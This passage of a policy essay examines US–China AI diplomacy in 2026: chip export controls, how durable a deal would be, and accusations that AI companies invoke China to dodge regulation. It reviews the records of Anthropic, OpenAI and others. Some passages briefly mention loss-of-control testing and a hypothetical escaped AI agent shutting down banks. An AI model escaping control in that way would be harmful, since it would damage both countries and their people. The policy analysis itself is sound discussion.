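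But export controls are useful as leverage only if Washington will trade them for something. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the controls were not up for negotiation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If that is the policy, China can't get the chips by accepting limits on AI. Washington can still threaten to tighten the controls further, but it already tightened them with the November rule without asking China for anything in return.

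To Beijing, the week can look like proof that restraint is meant only for China. American companies went on training their largest models, while Chinese companies lost access to rented chips. The security dilemma described earlier makes this reading hard to dispel, because a cautious American government would probably have issued the same rule as one that wanted to dominate China. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University attributed the rule to domestic pressure and struggles between departments. If so, the rule looks less like a plan against China, but American policy is also harder to predict. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't really know whom it can talk to.

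Bessent treats the race and the guardrails as separate matters. He pushed the rule through and then left for Shenzhen, where he was due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent considers work with Beijing on AI risks a priority but won't give up chip limits for it. Others want the same separation for different reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave export controls to other negotiators so that technical experts can get on with their work. Thorbecke fears that existential risks will be used as leverage in a trade dispute.

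Keeping export controls separate from AI safety talks makes sense for comparing tests and for an incident channel, which both sides need no matter who is ahead. It doesn't work for a pause or a cap on training, because those limit the race itself, and China would have to decide how much of its hope of catching up to surrender. So Bessent can probably get modest guardrails without bringing chip controls into the talks, but not the pause that the Democratic senators proposed.

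### Whether a deal would outlast its makers

Democrats won both houses of Congress sixteen days before Trump said in Shenzhen that all would be well while he and Xi were in charge. Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January.

The Democratic victory could mean that more members of Congress support common tests or a pause, but it could also make chip controls harder to loosen. Democrats have pressed Trump to tighten the controls, often with Republican support, and GZERO Media expects Congress to add more to the annual defense bill. If Congress writes the controls into law, Trump or a successor may be unable to loosen them for China, which is the most valuable concession Washington could offer.

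The parties are also divided internally. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that China might not be "a trustworthy partner" and that an AI channel would probably lead to intellectual property theft. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports that Steve Daines, a Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working together but also insisted that the United States stay ahead in AI.

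American chip policy has changed often enough to worry any partner. In January 2025, Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that the government never enforced and formally abolished in November 2026. In August 2025, Trump let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). He approved sales of the better H200 in December 2025, and his administration cut off China's access to rented chips in November 2026.

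China has changed course too. It imposed rare-earth controls and then shelved them, and American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that China hadn't fully honored its promises to buy farm goods. Xi faces no election, so he could keep a promise longer than an American president could, but few people in China could stop him from breaking one.

A treaty would bind the next American president more firmly than a summit promise. But it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president might still withdraw from it, as Trump did from the INF Treaty. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. Such institutions would help, but their officials couldn't preserve a deal if one government decided to leave.

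A deal in small installments might last longer because neither side would have to trust the other for long. For example, Washington could approve a shipment of better chips every three months, as long as inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to the same cap on training. If a new Congress stopped the shipments, China would have lost at most a few months of training. If China broke the cap, it would keep the chips it already had, so Washington would want the early shipments to be small.

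## The charge that companies use a China deal to avoid regulation

Several American companies have asked for something like such a cap, even though it would limit their own training runs. Critics in both countries doubt their motives. This matters for diplomacy because governments learn much of what they know about dangerous AI from the companies that build it. An official who thinks those companies are stalling, or trying to hold China back, will discount their warnings.

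### What the companies asked for

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't yet ask any company to slow down. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

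Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps don't have to come in that order, and he committed Anthropic to the first one immediately.

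The step involving China has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely. The levels in between include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. NPR reported that Amodei wrote that any agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability", unless it is so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

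He also wants to keep the American lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He reasons, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

Amodei hopes a slowdown could give safety researchers "an extra year or two", but the best Chinese models are probably only three to eight months behind, so American companies would use up their lead long before two years were over. A slowdown that long requires either Chinese cooperation or a much bigger lead. Amodei wants talks with Beijing to get the first, and tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation to get the second. In a separate paper on AI leadership, Anthropic wrote that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls might "lock in a 12-24 month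 lead", which is about as much time as Amodei wants.

Amodei and Altman both addressed the UN Security Council on September 23. Altman said that rival countries had sometimes come together "in the face of a powerful new technology" and should do so now, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The Standard's *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* reported that, according to an OpenAI executive, Altman planned to ask for common measures of what AI can do and for assessments of companies' safeguards. Amodei asked for "common global standards" for testing models and promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Both men were mainly asking for shared tests, which would be much easier to negotiate with China than a shared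 limit.

### Four different accusations

Critics of these proposals often run together four accusations that need different evidence.

The first accusation is that companies point to a future deal with China to postpone rules at home. A treaty could take a decade, and a company that persuaded Congress to wait for one would avoid those rules in the meantime. This seems rarer in print than the other three accusations, at least in so direct a form. Yoshua Bengio came close to it at the Security Council, where he told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because the companies had chosen to race. But Bengio wants binding international rules himself, so he was not accusing anyone of using them as a distraction.

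The signatories of the July statement asked for an international effort to develop tools. A week later, the AI Futures Project replied in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little setup time. If that is right, a company that wants to slow down doesn't need to wait for Beijing or for better tools. The paper doesn't make the first accusation, but its argument could be used to support it.

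The second accusation, nearly the reverse of the first, is that companies escape regulation by insisting that China will never restrain itself, so any American rule would let China win the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case at length, drawing on a forthcoming paper by the article's author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research group New America, told Transformer that the tactic was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

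The third accusation, made mostly by smaller companies and competition law specialists, is that joint limits would protect whoever is ahead. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told NPR that when powerful companies lock up a market, upstarts can only sell themselves or close. Nick Frosst, a cofounder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power and money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, which was leading the industry and preparing to go public.

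The fourth accusation comes from Beijing. Two days after Amodei's essay, the state newspaper China Daily called the slowdown campaign "self-serving" and a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. China Daily also compared the proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

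These accusations don't fit together well. A company that expects joint limits to protect it from competitors should want them soon, so it has no reason to use them to delay all limits. And a company can't easily tell Congress both that a deal with China is coming and that China will never make one. But different companies may be guilty of different things, and one company may change its argument from year to year.

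### China as an argument against rules

There is extensive evidence for the second accusation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The hearing was about a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data that was unrelated to China.

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China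 surge ahead.

OpenAI made similar arguments. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

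In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor the industry and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two political funds of its own. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but the company's president is unlikely to be working against its interests.

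Transformer discloses ties to one side of this argument. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has supported research groups that helped shape Biden's chip controls. But the article also criticizes Amodei, for promoting a strategy in which democracies use a lead in AI to pressure authoritarian states, and its quotations and spending figures are a matter of record regardless of who funds Transformer.

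It is hard to tell from the record whether companies are sincere, because a company that really feared Chinese domination would have run many of the same advertisements. Some companies mentioned China mainly to win military contracts, which has little to do with regulation. Companies also cite China to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites it as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". When every company concludes that beating China requires the policy that suits its own business, concern about China probably did not determine the policy.

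People who cite China as a reason not to regulate AI also leave out that China inspects public AI services and subjects them to security assessments. A state law requiring safety tests would not obviously put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors that face these checks.

This lobbying has hurt diplomacy. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

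### What companies did about rules at home

If a company believes its own warnings about the danger, it can be expected to accept binding rules in its own country without waiting for China. Opposition to such rules is what we would expect from a company that uses diplomacy as an excuse. The companies have acted quite differently on this, and some have changed their positions.

The best support for the first accusation is OpenAI's record. In 2023 Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) points out that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047. The company argued that such rules should come from Washington instead. In 2025, when Washington was considering its approach, OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary. In 2026 Altman suggested a US-led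 world forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. At each stage OpenAI preferred rules that were further away or easier to ignore than the ones under discussion.

A more generous explanation is that models became much more dangerous between 2024 and 2026 and Altman changed his mind. He now agrees with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that outsiders should test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He also wants governments to decide when to slow down, and has discussed this with the White House. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to take both sides of the industry's argument, which seems fair.

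The first accusation fits Anthropic least well. The company did ask for changes to California's SB 1047 that narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but it then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic has backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

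In June 2026, Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for the technology. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal published with that essay would require outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let a government agency block a model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would also include permanent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In September he had proposed negotiating the speed limit with China, so he has moved part of that proposal into his plan for domestic law.

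| Company | Rules at home | A coordinated slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed three state laws; now wants mandatory tests and an agency able to block models | Supports it, within the limits of the American lead |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; proposed voluntary federal rules in 2025; backed outside testing in 2026 | Supports it, if governments decide |
| Google DeepMind | Proposed an industry-funded standards body, voluntary at first | Supports it |
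| SpaceXAI | Its head reportedly helped stop an industry regulator in August 2026 | Its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's essay |
| Meta | Funded a group that campaigned against state-by-state rules | Zuckerberg thinks each lab should set its own pace |
| Nvidia | Its head reportedly helped stop the same regulator | Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, rejected a pause |

A company risks little by endorsing a bill that Congress seems unlikely to pass. Suppose an official initially sees a 50% chance that a company is sincere. If 80% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would endorse such a bill, an endorsement raises that chance only to about 67%. If the bill is about to pass, perhaps only 10% of insincere companies would endorse it, and if 80% of sincere ones still would, an endorsement raises the chance to about 89%. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may be the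 first to provide such a test.

Companies also hadn't visibly given up much by mid-September. None had named an upcoming model that pacing would delay, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same week Amodei addressed the Security Council. He may still have been sincere, since he had said that pacing didn't mean halting progress, and nobody outside knows whether the model could have come out sooner. But a promise to slow down is no use as a signal to Beijing if outsiders can't tell whether it is being kept.

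Karpf is unimpressed by the embedded evaluators, the one step Anthropic has actually taken. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, while Anthropic invites its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Karpf also expects that evaluators paid far less than the engineers beside them will end up applying for jobs at the company. Amodei seems to accept part of this objection, because he wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company. Until the law requires them, the evaluators are better evidence of Anthropic's good intentions than of real control over the company.

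Another danger is that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want a single American system instead of a patchwork of state laws. Brennan and colleagues warned in 2025 that a federal law requiring only disclosure could stop states from doing more. They were criticizing Amodei, who opposed the ban on state laws at the time and has since proposed much more than disclosure. Their warning still applies to any company that asks Congress to override state laws before saying which federal rules it would accept.

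Some state lawmakers who wrote AI laws don't see coordination between companies as a way to avoid regulation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Who gains from joint limits

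Whether joint limits protect big companies depends on the kind of limit. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the testing rules would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most startups would be exempt. A company that wanted to burden small competitors with paperwork would have set the thresholds much lower, though Anthropic might still benefit if its larger competitors were less prepared for the tests.

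A freeze would keep smaller companies behind, as David Bellamy complained, but a ceiling would let them catch up. If the rule stopped everyone from going beyond today's best models but let others train up to that level, the leaders would lose their advantage within months. Suspicion should therefore fall on companies that want to limit how fast everyone may improve but object to a fixed ceiling. Amodei's speed limit might warrant the same suspicion, depending on its design, because two companies that obey the same speed limit stay the same distance apart.

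The people making this accusation have interests too. Cohere and Perplexity both compete with the leading labs. Perplexity told NPR that it distrusts any company seeking regulation that "protects its market position". Four AI customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. They complain that the agreement would delay improvements to products they pay for, but any effective safety rule would also do that.

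Large companies can also avoid regulation by arguing that it would hurt small ones. The New Indian Express column reports that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each called Trump to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. The proposal failed. If the account is accurate, three of the world's richest companies used an argument about protecting smaller competitors to block a proposal they disliked. Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, later posted that "Dario is right" about slowing down, which shows that an executive can endorse restraint without committing to much.

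Companies may also want regulation because it would make the government's decisions easier to predict. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another, with few published rules about how it decided. Any company planning to sell shares would prefer a predictable test to a sudden government order. That motive is selfish, but a company can have it without exaggerating the danger or wanting China held back.

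### How much of Beijing's accusation is true

Chinese commentators are right that the proposals are partly aimed at China. Amodei says so openly, writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and that China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. His company would also benefit commercially from a crackdown on distillation and restrictions on cheaper Chinese competitors. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong called Amodei's essay an attempt to "hang on to a vanishing market lead" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

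Chinese commentators go too far when they treat the danger as an invention. On September 14, the day of the China Daily editorial, China published TC260's framework, which warns of the same self-improving AI that Amodei had described two days earlier. The editorial ended by calling for cooperation in cases where neither country could manage the consequences alone. Beijing apparently objects more to the demand that came with Amodei's warning than to the warning itself.

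State media also blamed American politicians who disagree with Amodei. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials who refuse to consider one, such as Mike Johnson, both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". That suspicion is sensible, but if calls to slow down and calls to speed up are both evidence that Americans want to contain China, no American position could count against the theory.

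The New Indian Express column makes a more precise criticism, using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The column argues that Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more. Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. Even if his motives are good, that balance makes Chinese leaders less likely to believe him about the danger, and his plan for cooperation needs that belief most.

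### Why motives settle less than critics think

Some of these leaders were worried before they had AI companies to protect. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he cofounded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei worked on a well-known paper about AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. These early warnings are good evidence that the fear is real but weak evidence about any particular policy, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still choose the remedy that suits their company. Two years after his warning, Altman also described China's supposed Manhattan Project to officials.

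Defenders also argue that fear can't simply be good for business, because many large technology companies play the danger down. Mint's *AI safety crisis reaches UN* reports that Huang and Zuckerberg both rejected the slowdown. But their companies have commercial reasons to oppose it, which weakens this argument. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose from a slowdown, and Meta trails the leaders and would be stuck behind them. Companies at the front mostly support pacing, while a chip seller and a company further back do not, as someone who suspected commercial motives would expect. Musk is an exception, as is Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who also supports slowing down.

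The government's treatment of Anthropic fits poorly with the idea that the company is using the state for its own ends. The Pentagon blacklisted it in March 2026, and Trump promised that nothing Amodei wrote would stop American progress. Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. One answer is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. But they usually do so with the government's help, and Anthropic has had little help from the government.

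Whether the United States and China share an interest in avoiding catastrophe depends on the danger and on what each government stands to lose. If an escaped AI agent could shut down banks in both countries, both governments would have reason to prevent it, whether Amodei is sincere or promoting his company. A company's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word, for example on how close its unreleased models are to improving themselves. Governments can rely less on companies' word by sending their own testers.

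### What is left of the accusation

The companies that most clearly used China to fight regulation did so by talking about a race, and some of them, like Meta, don't want a deal with China at all. The charge that companies use a deal to avoid regulation is therefore mostly wrong about which companies used China and how. It might apply mainly to OpenAI, which resisted nearby rules and then proposed distant ones. OpenAI's support for outside testing in 2026 is evidence against the charge, but its response to an actual bill will be stronger evidence.

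Amodei's position has a narrower version of the same problem. He accepts tests and audits whatever China does, but he would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. If the lead shrank to a month, they could slow down by only a month, and China would be the reason not to wait longer. This may be reasonable for someone who fears a Chinese victory. It also means that the slowdown, the strongest restraint he proposes, would be shortest when the race was closest and, in the models described earlier, most dangerous.

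Binding American rules would do more than another essay to ease the suspicion in Washington and Beijing. Congress could require outside tests and evaluators at every frontier company without asking China for anything. That would remove the excuse of waiting for a treaty. It would also give Chinese officials the evidence they have asked for that safety rules apply to American companies too. It would not resolve their complaint about chips, and Amodei doesn't want it to.
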